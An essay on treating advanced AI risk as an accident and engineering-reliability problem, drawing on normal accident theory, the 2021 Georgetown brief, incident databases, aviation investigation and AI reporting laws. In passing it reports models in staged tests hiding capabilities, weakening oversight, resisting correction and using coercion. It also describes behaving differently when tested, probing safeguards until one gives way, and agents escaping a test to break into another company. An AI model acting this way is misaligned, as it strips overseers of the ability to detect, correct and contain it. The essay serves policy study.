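# Framing advanced AI danger as accident risk and engineering reliability

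## What it means to treat AI danger as an accident problem

The accident framing treats the danger from advanced artificial intelligence as the unintended failure of a complex system, which engineering and oversight can make rarer and less harmful. Its methods come from airlines, nuclear operators and armed forces, which have long experience of disaster. These organizations test equipment before they use it, collect reports of faults and close calls, and investigate accidents. They also ask for assurance, meaning evidence and argument that justify confidence in a system's safety before and during use. People who brief governments on catastrophic AI risk have often recommended the same practices.

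Suppose an adviser tells a defence official that an AI missile-warning system may mistake sunlight for a launch, a scenario similar to the missile-defence example in *AI Accidents*, a Georgetown University policy brief (Arnold and Toner, 2021). The official can start working on the problem the same week. Engineers can expose the system to sunlight at many angles and count the false alarms. The ministry can require a second sensor of a different type to agree before anyone responds, and write a maximum error rate into the contract.

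Suppose instead the adviser says that a future AI system may work against its operators, behaving well while they watch and differently when they do not. The official has no error rate to write down. A good test result might mean that the system is safe, or that it recognised the test. A human supervisor helps only if they can tell what the system is doing. The sunlight problem is easier to act on because engineers can measure it and an office already exists to fix it. It is not necessarily the smaller problem, since a false alarm could start a war.

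### Accidents, misuse and structure

By 2019 most writers on AI policy sorted risks into accidents and misuse. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that this division omits structural risk, which arises from incentives and competition between actors and can exist without anyone making an error or acting maliciously. They described misuse risk as the possibility that people use AI unethically, most clearly when they intend harm, as with fabricated video for political disruption. Accident risk covers harm from AI systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misinterprets its surroundings and hits something.

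Their illustration was the European railways of 1914. According to one prominent account of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, which helped cause and widen the war. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them, though historians still argue about how much the railways mattered.

The label matters because it affects policy. People worried about misuse try to change a malicious person's motives or access to the technology, while people worried about accidents want the engineer to be more patient, competent or cautious. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that in a structural problem, changing one person's behaviour barely changes the level of risk.

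Real cases rarely stay inside one category. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Later investigation showed that the car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, engineers had switched the emergency brake off, because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, add a further layer from the findings of the US National Transportation Safety Board: managers had the means to check afterwards on how their test drivers behaved, and rarely used them. The board blamed an inadequate safety culture. So the same death was a technical accident, a management failure and a product of market pressure. (There is also a dispute about the word itself,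 as in the forum discussion *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, over whether harm from negligence counts as an accident at all.)

By then, machine-learning researchers had given "accident" a technical meaning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a paper by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design". It also described them more loosely as cases where a designer had a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. The paper sorted accidents by where the design process went wrong, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot as an example.

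The designer may have written the wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for cleaning quickly may knock over a vase, and one rewarded for seeing no mess may switch off its own vision. The designer may also know the right objective but find it impractical to check often, as when the robot would have to ask staff about every stray object before throwing it out. Even with the right objective, the robot may learn poorly. It may experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket, or carry habits from the office to a factory floor where they are dangerous.

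Amodei and colleagues left superintelligent machines out of their discussion of accidents because they thought extreme scenarios led to imprecise speculation and weren't needed for a productive discussion. That choice made AI safety look like ordinary engineering and gave researchers problems they could begin experimenting on at once. It also tied the idea of an accident to the designer's intentions, which Raji and Dobbe object to. In the fatal Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, in 2016, the driver could have overridden the system at any moment, so the safety feature technically worked. But he had come to rely on the automation and was not ready to act. Defining an accident by comparing the system's output with its designer's purpose leaves out much of what went wrong.

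### Can careful organisations prevent accidents?

In the 1980s, sociologists were already arguing about whether care is enough to prevent accidents. Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. He argued that certain systems will eventually have accidents whatever precautions people take, and he called these normal accidents. Such systems are interactively complex and tightly coupled. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines interactive complexity as the potential for parts to interact in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or cannot immediately understand. It defines a tightly coupled system as one whose parts depend so closely on each other that a change in one quickly alters the rest.

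A normal accident requires a system that is both complex and tightly coupled. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so when it fails people at least understand why. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a colleague can take the class if a lecturer falls ill.

According to the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, four things failed at Three Mile Island. Three of them had failed before, and the fourth was a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have dealt with any one of these failures, but together they produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators responded as they had been trained to, which made matters worse, and over half the core melted. Perrow concluded that trying harder would not prevent such accidents, and that society should abandon, shrink or fundamentally redesign some systems with the potential for catastrophe. He called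 these accidents "normal", but did not mean that they were frequent. He excluded Chernobyl, the Bhopal chemical leak and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger from the category because they resulted from large, avoidable mistakes.

A group at Berkeley instead studied organisations that run dangerous operations with very few disasters. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) examined flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers, where a young crew launches and lands jets on a crowded deck and almost the whole crew changes about every forty months. They attributed the carriers' safety to constant retraining and an unusual spread of authority. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the deck has a duty to halt flight operations if he sees a danger, without asking a superior, and nobody punishes him if he is wrong.

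The two theories seem to contradict each other, and each has a weakness that matters for AI. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that Perrow placed nuclear weapons and aircraft among the systems most prone to accidents. Yet no nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident, and airliners seldom crash. (The political scientist Scott Sagan, who studied close calls with nuclear weapons, nonetheless sided with Perrow.) The carriers were an easier case than they seemed, because the sailor only has authority to stop a landing, and stopping one is nearly always safe. The organisations in these studies also had stable technology and nearly complete technical knowledge of their own operations.

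AI developers have neither. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that they cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge when they train a new model. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) draws on both theories and concludes that giving AI a larger role in a system makes the system harder for its operators to understand, which makes normal accidents more common. The paper also describes an attempt to reconcile the theories, in which each is right at a different time. A careful organisation stays safe for years while its daily practice drifts away from its written procedures, and then an emergency demands close coordination that its people have forgotten how to provide.

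### Reliability is not safety

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks both sides of that debate wrongly assume that accidents begin when a part fails. In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system does what its specification requires, under stated conditions, for a stated time. Safety is the absence of unacceptable losses. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) argues that a system can have either property without the other.

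Leveson's best-known example is the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft deployed its landing legs during descent, the movement produced spurious signals, as engineers knew legs of this design did. The programmers understood such signals to mean that the craft had landed, so the onboard software shut off the descent engines, and the craft fell and was destroyed. The legs, the software and the engines had each met their requirements, so nothing had failed in the engineer's sense, and more reliable parts would not have prevented the crash. Leveson and colleagues also cite the starker case of Chernobyl, where an accident happened even though the calculated mean time between failures for nuclear plants of that design is 10,000 years.

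On this account, a system fails only relative to a requirement that somebody wrote or assumed. Testing an AI system against its specification therefore measures reliability, and it measures safety only to the extent that the specification rules out the harms people care about. The cleaning robot that switches off its own vision, for example, gets a perfect score. A specification for a missile sensor can be fairly complete, but nobody knows how to write a fairly complete one for a general-purpose AI agent, which may get almost any instruction in almost any setting.

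Still, the lander's software would have been easy to correct once somebody spotted the mistake. If the programmers had written it to ignore signals from the legs until the craft was near the ground, it would have done so.

### In what sense misalignment is an accident

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals that differ from those its developers or users intended. A system has a "goal" in this sense if its actions tend towards some result and it is apt to try another route when one is blocked, which does not imply consciousness. Deceptive behaviour misleads the system's overseers, for example by changing when the system detects a test. Power-seeking means acquiring access, resources or influence beyond what the task requires. An agent told to tidy a database would be power-seeking if it also gave itself an administrator's account, even if the extra access made the tidying quicker.

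The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists all of these among the possible sources of loss of control. The code, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes that risk as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". There is experimental evidence for some of these sources. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies guide for policy readers, Musheno reports that models in staged tests have hidden their capabilities, weakened oversight, resisted correction and used coercion under pressure. He adds that studies have not shown a released model to hold a lasting objective incompatible with human control.

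Misalignment is an accident in the sense that nobody wanted it. It fits the 2016 definition because the harmful behaviour follows from a developer choosing a poor objective or training the system carelessly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still groups loss of control with reliability problems, under "malfunctions". This framing makes the remedy the developers' job, since they made the error and can look for it.

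AI accidents differ from other accidents in that the behaviour itself is directed at an end. Amodei and colleagues listed an example without making much of it. Their robot, rewarded for an office free of messes, might hide when people are around so that they cannot tell it about new ones. Nobody intended the robot to hide, but the hiding is not a random fault. The robot hides because people are its source of correction, and it would hide more if they tried to correct it more often.

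If two safeguards each miss one dangerous event in a hundred, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same event once in 10,000 times. Engineers know that independence can fail even with inert parts. On Challenger, Leveson and colleagues note, the failure of the first O-ring seal led to the failure of the backup. But even if the misses are independent, a system that keeps trying blindly has about a 63 per cent chance of getting past both safeguards at least once in 10,000 attempts. A system that learns from each blocked attempt would need far fewer attempts, and once it found a gap it could use it again.

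Google DeepMind's safety strategy now divides the old accident category along this line. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) separates mistakes from misalignment. It says that testing and other standard safety practices should drastically reduce the risk from mistakes, which involve no adversary. It addresses misalignment with a separate strategy that starts with better oversight of what the system does. Ordinary failures can still be dangerous. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption from AI could by itself cause people to lose control, even if no AI system gained it.

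### Four assumptions

The engineering models that officials have borrowed for AI come from different fields, but they share four assumptions about the system that might fail.

1. People can survive failures and study them. A crash or a near miss (an event that caused no harm but could easily have done so) leaves behind evidence, investigators and time to change the design before the next one.
2. The hazardous object does not work against its safeguards. A part may break and take a safety device with it, but it does not look for a way round the device.
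3. The operator can switch the system off. Whatever else has gone wrong, someone with authority can stop it before the harm spreads.
4. Behaviour under test predicts behaviour in use. If the test conditions resemble the real ones closely enough, a system that passes will go on behaving as it did when it passed.

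## The 2021 Georgetown report on AI accidents

Arnold and Toner published *AI Accidents* in July 2021, sixteen months before the release of ChatGPT. They worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, and wrote mainly for US federal policymakers. Many people already worried about deliberate misuse of AI, such as attacks by drone swarms, and Arnold and Toner wanted officials to worry about unintended disasters as well. They argued that machine learning is very good at some tasks but fragile in ways that are hard to predict, and that companies and armed forces will adopt it anyway because the benefits are large and their competitors are in a hurry.

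### Two earlier warnings about military systems

Two reports from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank in Washington, had already brought accident research to this audience. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, compared a weapon that chooses its own targets with one that waits for a person to approve each shot. Both may have the same sensor and the same flaw, but they differ in how much harm they can do before somebody stops them, which Scharre calls damage potential. Damage potential depends on the task and the setting, the delay between a failure and its correction, the weapon's speed and reach, and how much ammunition it carries. A weapon that needs no approval could keep hitting the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, and other copies might do the same because they run the same software. Scharre compares the person who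 approves each shot to a circuit breaker, because that person may not prevent the first mistake but can stop the weapon from repeating it.

Scharre drew on Perrow's theory of normal accidents and did not expect testing to remove the risk. Rigorous testing can sometimes reduce software errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per thousand lines of code. The F-35 fighter has over 20 million lines, so even at that rate it would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Small probabilities also add up. The Patriot air-defence system could have millions of encounters with friendly forces in a war, and if it had a one in 10,000 chance of hitting its own side each time, it would do so a hundred times per million encounters.

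Scharre found one encouraging military example in SUBSAFE, a submarine safety programme that the US Navy set up in 1963. The Navy had lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, but by 2003 it had never lost one that SUBSAFE had certified. He thought it effectively impossible to hold every military unit and country with autonomous weapons to that standard.

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, was gloomier in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), arguing that technological superiority is different from security and that pursuing it probably makes accidents more likely. Deterrence discourages attacks but does not prevent mistakes. Rivals soon acquire the same technology and will probably spend less on making it safe. Danzig therefore wanted the armed forces to plan for accidents as well as attacks, design systems that recover easily from failure, and agree with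 America's opponents on reporting systems and contingency plans.

He also thought the benefit of keeping a human operator "in the loop" was small and shrinking. He warned in Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018) that by the time a decision reaches the operator, it is probably too late. Scharre had conceded part of this, writing that letting an inattentive passenger grab the wheel of a driverless car in fast, dense traffic is "merely the illusion of control". An operator reduces damage potential only if the machine is slow enough, and the operator alert enough, to correct it in time.

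In *Machine Failing* (2024), Jeffrey Ding objected that research of this kind starts too late because it examines how armed forces use software once they have it, by which time contractors have made critical safety decisions during development.

### Three kinds of failure

Arnold and Toner extended the argument to hospitals, power grids and taxis. They used a framework from DeepMind's safety team to sort AI failures into three classes, which they illustrated with twelve invented scenarios.

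A failure of robustness happens when unusual input makes a system malfunction. In one scenario, a company trains its driverless taxis to brake when they detect a face near the windshield, and its engineers demonstrate that this works by stepping in front of speeding cars. Several cities then cover their buses with advertisements for a Bruce Springsteen tour. The taxis mistake his face for a pedestrian's, and their sudden stops cause thousands of collisions.

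In a failure of specification, the system's goal differs subtly from what its designer or operator intended. In one example, a power company's software earns huge profits during a heat wave by rapidly shifting output between plants to exploit local price differences. The software doesn't account for wear and tear, so dozens of turbines break and the grid fails.

A failure of assurance means that people cannot adequately monitor or control a system while it runs. In the brief's example, software directs New York's ambulances very well through November and December. On 1 January it starts sending them all to a few hospitals in Queens, and patients die in the traffic outside. The dispatchers see the strange pattern but don't intervene, because the software's odd decisions have always turned out well before. The example also shows that the classes of failure overlap. The change of date presumably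 caused the software to malfunction, which is a robustness problem, and the malfunction led to disaster because nobody intervened.

Endnotes trace ten of the twelve scenarios to real events or to earlier writing about accidents. The taxi story is based on a case in which a face on a bus advertisement fooled a Chinese system. The endnote for the ambulance scenario cites the page where Scharre describes eight F-22 fighters whose computers all shut down as they crossed the international date line. Everyone knew about the line, but testing had missed its effect on the software.

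This method can show that a type of disaster is possible, but reveals little about its probability, which Arnold and Toner did not try to estimate. They listed conditions that make accidents more likely or worse: competitive pressure, complicated systems, machines too fast for people to stop, untrained or distracted users, and many copies of one model with the same flaw. Their example of competitive pressure was the Boeing 737 MAX, which does not use machine learning. Boeing rushed the aircraft's development to compete with Airbus, and two of them crashed.

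### From a glare to a retaliatory strike

Tadjdeh's *National Defense* article, *How AI Could Go Disastrously Wrong*, opened with the most alarming of the twelve scenarios. In it, US Strategic Command has a new missile-defence system called Global Eye. Because seconds matter in missile defence, the software can fire interceptors without human approval if it detects a launch with high certainty. One day, unusual atmospheric conditions over the Bering Strait create a glare on the horizon. The software misclassifies the glare as a series of missile launches and fires. China's early-warning radar picks up the interceptors as they reach the stratosphere, and Chinese commanders, believing they are under attack, order a retaliatory strike.

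Arnold and Toner did not match their recommendations to these steps, but each recommendation applies to at least one of them. They wanted government and industry to share reports of accidents and near misses, which could have warned the designers about glare. The endnote cites a precedent from 1983, when a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles and the officer on duty judged it a false alarm. They also wanted more money for safety research, which might have prevented the launch by producing software that becomes less certain when its input looks unfamiliar. Better standards and testing could have kept Global Eye out of service if somebody had thought to test it with that kind of glare.

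Arnold and Toner's proposal for international cooperation is relevant to the Chinese decision. The commanders might have waited if they'd had a quick way to learn of the mistake. Arnold and Toner suggested research alliances, standards bodies and possible engagement with China, but did not mention a hotline.

None of the four recommendations deals directly with Global Eye firing without a person's approval. Scharre would have a person approve each launch if time allowed, but the system exists to save seconds, and requiring approval would lose them. Arnold and Toner listed excessive speed as a risk factor but did not say when speed is worth the danger.

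### How close the brief comes to misalignment

All twelve scenarios use technology that already existed in 2021 or seemed likely to exist soon. The brief never mentions artificial general intelligence or superintelligence.

The report comes closest to discussing misalignment when it describes reward hacking, a kind of specification failure in which a system meets its stated objective exactly but misses the purpose behind it. In its example, a chip manufacturer tells its software to minimise unplanned outages on the packaging line this quarter. The software sends commands that overheat and destroy the factory's six lithography machines, each worth over $100 million. The packaging line has no outages because it has no chips to package and never starts, and the company goes bankrupt.

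The software is effectively pursuing a goal that nobody at the company intended, which is enough to call it misaligned. But it does not hide what it is doing or resist correction. Investigators can work out afterwards what happened, and a better instruction would probably have prevented it. Arnold and Toner hoped that testing would catch most failures of this kind, but warned that even the most rigorous testing would miss some. One of their own laboratory examples gives a further reason to doubt testing, because it involved a robot that had learned to trick its human monitor into thinking it was succeeding at its task.

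The brief goes further in a single sentence on assurance, which says that an AI system might actively resist control, either by design or through a strategy it learned in training. The scenario that follows covers only resistance by design. In that scenario, faulty wiring causes an airliner's autopilot to bank hard on its way into Dallas. When the pilots pull back on the control wheel, a stabilisation feature dampens their input, as it does with any sudden movement, and the plane crashes into a hotel. The brief gives officials no example of learned resistance, and none of its recommendations specifically address it.

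Scharre had drawn the same boundary. He wrote in a footnote that artificial general intelligence could bring more serious challenges, and referred readers to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In a *Foreign Affairs* article that CNAS (2019) excerpted, he told readers they had no need to fear a robot uprising. He saw the danger as countries believing they were in a race and rushing to deploy unsafe systems.

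### What became of the recommendations

Work on standards has made some progress. Congress had already told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write a framework for managing AI risks, and NIST has done so. Arnold and Toner also wanted NIST to build a National AI Testbed, a shared platform of data, code and test environments on which anyone could stress-test a system. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, their colleague Hoffmann (2025) still described AI standards as in their infancy, with few agreed techniques for ensuring that a system is safe.

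The effect on research funding is harder to judge, partly because Arnold and Toner set no target. They wrote that almost none of the billions spent each year on AI research and development went to safety. Congress had just called on the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy to invest in "trustworthy AI", but Arnold and Toner said it was not yet clear how much money would follow.

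The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published shared definitions of AI incidents and hazards in 2024. It also has a common framework for reporting incidents. According to McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, this framework led to work on incident standards at two other bodies, ETSI and ISO.

CSET itself did the most to follow up the proposal for sharing information about accidents. It could build on the AI Incident Database, which McGregor had begun in 2018 after noticing that the aviation and nuclear industries learn from systematic records of their failures, while AI companies kept repeating one another's mistakes. The database opened to the public in November 2020. People submit news reports of harm involving AI, and editors check and index them. It held 547 incidents by September 2023 and more than 1,200 by October 2025.

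Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, explained that a volunteer database was not enough because it depends on what journalists write and what readers send in, so nobody knows which incidents it is missing. Voluntary reporting by organisations has similar problems. In health care, it missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare. Dixon and Frase therefore proposed a hybrid system in which the law would require companies to report certain incidents, professionals could report others voluntarily, and the public could report too. An independent board would investigate the most significant cases, much as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes.

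*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, January 2025) proposes that mandatory reports cover the type and severity of the harm, what contributed to it, technical documents on the model and its training data, the safeguards in place, and how people responded. Companies would have to report incidents, in which harm occurred, and near misses, such as a driverless car running a stop sign at an empty crossing. Reporting would be voluntary for hazards, which are unsafe conditions that have not yet led to any event. The proposal excludes hypothetical and systemic risks because too many reports could overwhelm the system.

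That boundary makes sense for cars, but it has important consequences for misalignment. A developer might discover in its own laboratory that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Nobody has been harmed, and there may be no single event in which somebody nearly was. Under these definitions, the discovery looks more like a hazard than a near miss, so the developer could keep it private.

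The United States has no comprehensive national system of this kind. In *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), ARI was still asking Congress for a voluntary hub. The European Union and California require some reports, but only in the most serious cases. In June 2026, members of Congress introduced H.R. 9333, a bill that could lead to federal reporting. McGregor blames liability law for much of the delay. A frank account of how a product hurt someone helps engineers, but it can also help a plaintiff's lawyer, so the companies that understand failures best have the strongest reason not to write them down. He advises governments to start with security incidents, since companies are already used to sharing information about them.

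### What the recorded incidents show

Hoffmann used the database to study how AI causes harm in practice. She started with more than 200 incidents that CSET had annotated under a 2023 framework, which counts an event as AI harm only if the system's behaviour is directly linked to the damage. She derived six mechanisms of harm from patterns that recurred in these incidents. Because this first set was not random and the database had grown by over half since the work began, she then checked the mechanisms against a random sample of 200 incidents.

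| Mechanism | How the harm arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds the system to do harm | Apps that make fake nude images of real people |
| Misuse | A user turns a system to a harmful purpose its developer did not intend | State-backed hackers using ChatGPT for phishing |
| Attack | Somebody subverts the system itself | Prompts that defeat a chatbot's safeguards |
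| AI failure | The system makes errors, breaks down or shows bias | Software in Arkansas that miscalculated home-care hours for disabled people |
| Failure of human oversight | The people in charge do not notice or overrule a bad output | Visa cancellations in the United Kingdom |
| Integration harm | The system works as intended but does damage in its setting | A gunshot detector in Chicago that slowed the police response to emergency calls |

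AI failure was by far the most common mechanism, accounting for 89 of the 200 incidents, and most of the incidents were unintentional. This supports Arnold and Toner's main claim that people keep installing AI systems for jobs the systems cannot do reliably.

The British visa case is also uncomfortably close to the report's ambulance scenario. A testing company used voice recognition to catch people who had sent someone else to take their English test. Over three years the software flagged 97 per cent of the recordings, and anyone should have recognized from that rate that something was wrong with it. Two staff members had to agree before the company declared a result invalid, but reviewers still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests. The government cancelled thousands of visas based on those results.

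Specification failures are harder to find in Hoffmann's categories, though they are probably there. Starbucks matched staffing to expected customers with an algorithm that gave employees constantly changing shifts at short notice. Hoffmann classes this as integration harm because the software did what Starbucks wanted. Arnold and Toner might have called it a specification failure because the objective left out something that mattered to people.

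The totals are rough, partly because the database over-represents incidents that attract journalists' attention. When the evidence did not show whether a developer had intended harm, Hoffmann assumed that the harm was unintentional, which favours the view of AI harm as accidental. In another 48 incidents she could not tell whether the harm was by design or through misuse, but both are deliberate. The 2021 brief set deliberate harm aside, so an official who read only that brief would miss a large part of what the database records.

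The harms Hoffmann describes also differ in scale from those in the scenarios. Wrongful arrests, fatal car crashes and thousands of unjust court decisions are serious, but far smaller than a power grid collapsing or a nuclear-armed state retaliating against a false alarm. Disasters of that size would be rare even if the danger were real, so a few years of news reports cannot measure the danger or refute the scenarios.

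Hoffmann also found that harm had so far correlated only weakly with a model's capabilities, since many of the worst cases involved simple, single-purpose software. This is a good reason to regulate simple software, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a far more capable system might pursue its own goals, because a database of reported harms cannot include a system that has concealed its aims and not yet acted on them. The AIAAIC repository, the other public collection meant to cover AI harms of every kind, excludes artificial general intelligence and superintelligence by rule.

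## Aviation as a model: crash investigation and near-miss reporting

Aviation already has the kind of board that Dixon and Frase proposed for serious AI incidents. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes but cannot order changes, so it depends on a regulator with the power to act. It also depends on pilots who report their own mistakes and on recorders that survive the crash. Most of the AI proposals of 2026 copy only one or two parts of this system.

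### How the system works

Before an airline can carry passengers in a new type of aircraft, the manufacturer has to show the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that the design meets its rules. A failure that would destroy a large airliner must be "extremely improbable", which engineers usually take to mean about once in a billion flight hours. The FAA also certifies factories, airlines, mechanics and pilots, and it can ground a whole fleet. It lets manufacturers' own employees do much of the checking, a practice that critics attacked after the two 737 MAX crashes.

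Congress created the NTSB in 1967 within the Department of Transportation and made it fully independent in 1975 so that it could criticise the department freely. Its investigators determine a probable cause and recommend changes, but they do not decide who is liable. Federal law bars lawyers from using the board's report as evidence in a suit for damages, although they can use much of the factual record behind it. The manufacturer, the airline and the unions can lend experts to an investigation. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) suggests that companies cooperate more readily because the board has no regulatory authority and because taking part gives them access to information about the accident.

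Near-miss reporting grew out of a crash that a shared warning could have prevented. In December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators then learned that a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of clearance six weeks earlier and had narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

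The FAA responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which it asked NASA to run because NASA does not regulate airlines. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong. NASA's analysts remove anything that identifies the reporter and warn the industry about the hazard. The FAA may not use the report to punish the reporter unless it concerns a crime or an accident. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, a pilot who filed a report within ten days can still avoid a fine or suspension, provided the violation was inadvertent and the pilot has had no other in the past five years. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975, according to Wei and Heim, who call it the gold standard for voluntary reporting.

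Flight recorders collect evidence without depending on anyone's willingness to talk. One recorder stores at least the last 25 hours of measurements such as speed, altitude and control positions, and another stores the sounds in the cockpit. Regulators decide in advance what the recorders must capture, so an airline cannot choose after a crash which data to keep.

Flying has become much safer since the system took shape. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from one in 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 7.9 million in 2008–2017 and one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a nearly fortyfold improvement. Investigation and reporting explain only part of this. Jet engines also became more reliable, simulators improved training, and engineers invented devices that warn pilots of high ground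 and other aircraft, though accident investigations were often the reason such devices became compulsory.

### The January 2025 collision

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet about to land at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter. All 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter died. It was the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

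The helicopter was flying above the altitude published for its route, and its crew missed part of a controller's message because another transmission blocked it. AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* lists both as contributing factors. The NTSB also asked why a crew error like this could kill 67 people, whereas an inquiry meant to assign blame might have stopped at the crew. It found that the FAA had put a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, and it criticised an "overreliance" on pilots watching out for each other's aircraft. The probable cause in the final report, as quoted by the California television station KEYT, included the FAA's failure to regularly review the routes and available data and to act on earlier recommendations.

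The FAA had plenty of data to review. In March 2025 the board reported that, between October 2021 and December 2024, airliners and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. In 85 of those cases they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

A year after the crash, the board presented 74 findings and 50 recommendations, addressed to the FAA, the Army, and the departments of War and Transportation, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*. One recommendation was that the FAA require aircraft to carry ADS-B In, which receives the positions other aircraft broadcast and can warn a pilot of a conflict. The board had been recommending the technology for years. Jennifer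 Homendy, the board's chair, said it could have alerted the jet's pilots 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before.

By September 2026 the board had judged the FAA's responses to 11 of its 33 recommendations to the agency "unacceptable". *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’* (Shepardson, 2026) explains that the board uses this label when an agency disagrees with a recommendation, offers an alternative that would not solve the problem, or takes too long. The FAA had done some of what the board wanted, ordering controllers to keep planes and helicopters apart and finishing a review of helicopter routes in four cities. But it had not committed to a rule on ADS-B In, and its administrator said he would prefer direction from Congress.

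Congress had not settled the matter either. The ROTOR Act, which covers ADS-B In, passed the Senate unanimously in December 2025, then fell one vote short of the two-thirds it needed in the House under a fast-track procedure. The House passed a broader rival, the ALERT Act, by 396 to 10 in April 2026. The NTSB had judged in March that the ALERT Act's revised text would address its recommendations by requiring the agencies to act (*Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board*, 2026). In July, Homendy still insisted that agencies must implement all 50 recommendations to prevent another such accident (*Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, 2026).

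The board is weak partly because it is independent. If it could write rules, it would have to weigh their cost, and after the next crash it might be investigating its own decision. Airlines and manufacturers would also have more reason to be guarded in what they told it. But the arrangement only works if somebody else acts on the findings. For aircraft, the FAA at least has the legal power to do so. A board that investigated AI companies in the United States would have no equivalent regulator to send its findings to.

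### Which AI incidents companies must report

When Wei and Heim surveyed the field in July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted mandates for reporting incidents with general-purpose AI. Several American states have since followed.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat to the public (Brookings, *What is California's AI safety law*). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours, the shortest fixed period that CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* mentions in its comparison of such rules. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) identifies it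 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The code of practice, quoted earlier on loss of control, gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

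The first big test of these laws came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from an internal test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI notified the EU authorities. In California, however, emergency services official Jonathan Snow told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

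The threshold is high because SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Most of its categories require actual harm. Someone must be injured or killed after a theft of model weights or a loss of control, or a catastrophic risk must come to pass. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception occurs outside an evaluation designed to produce such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk.

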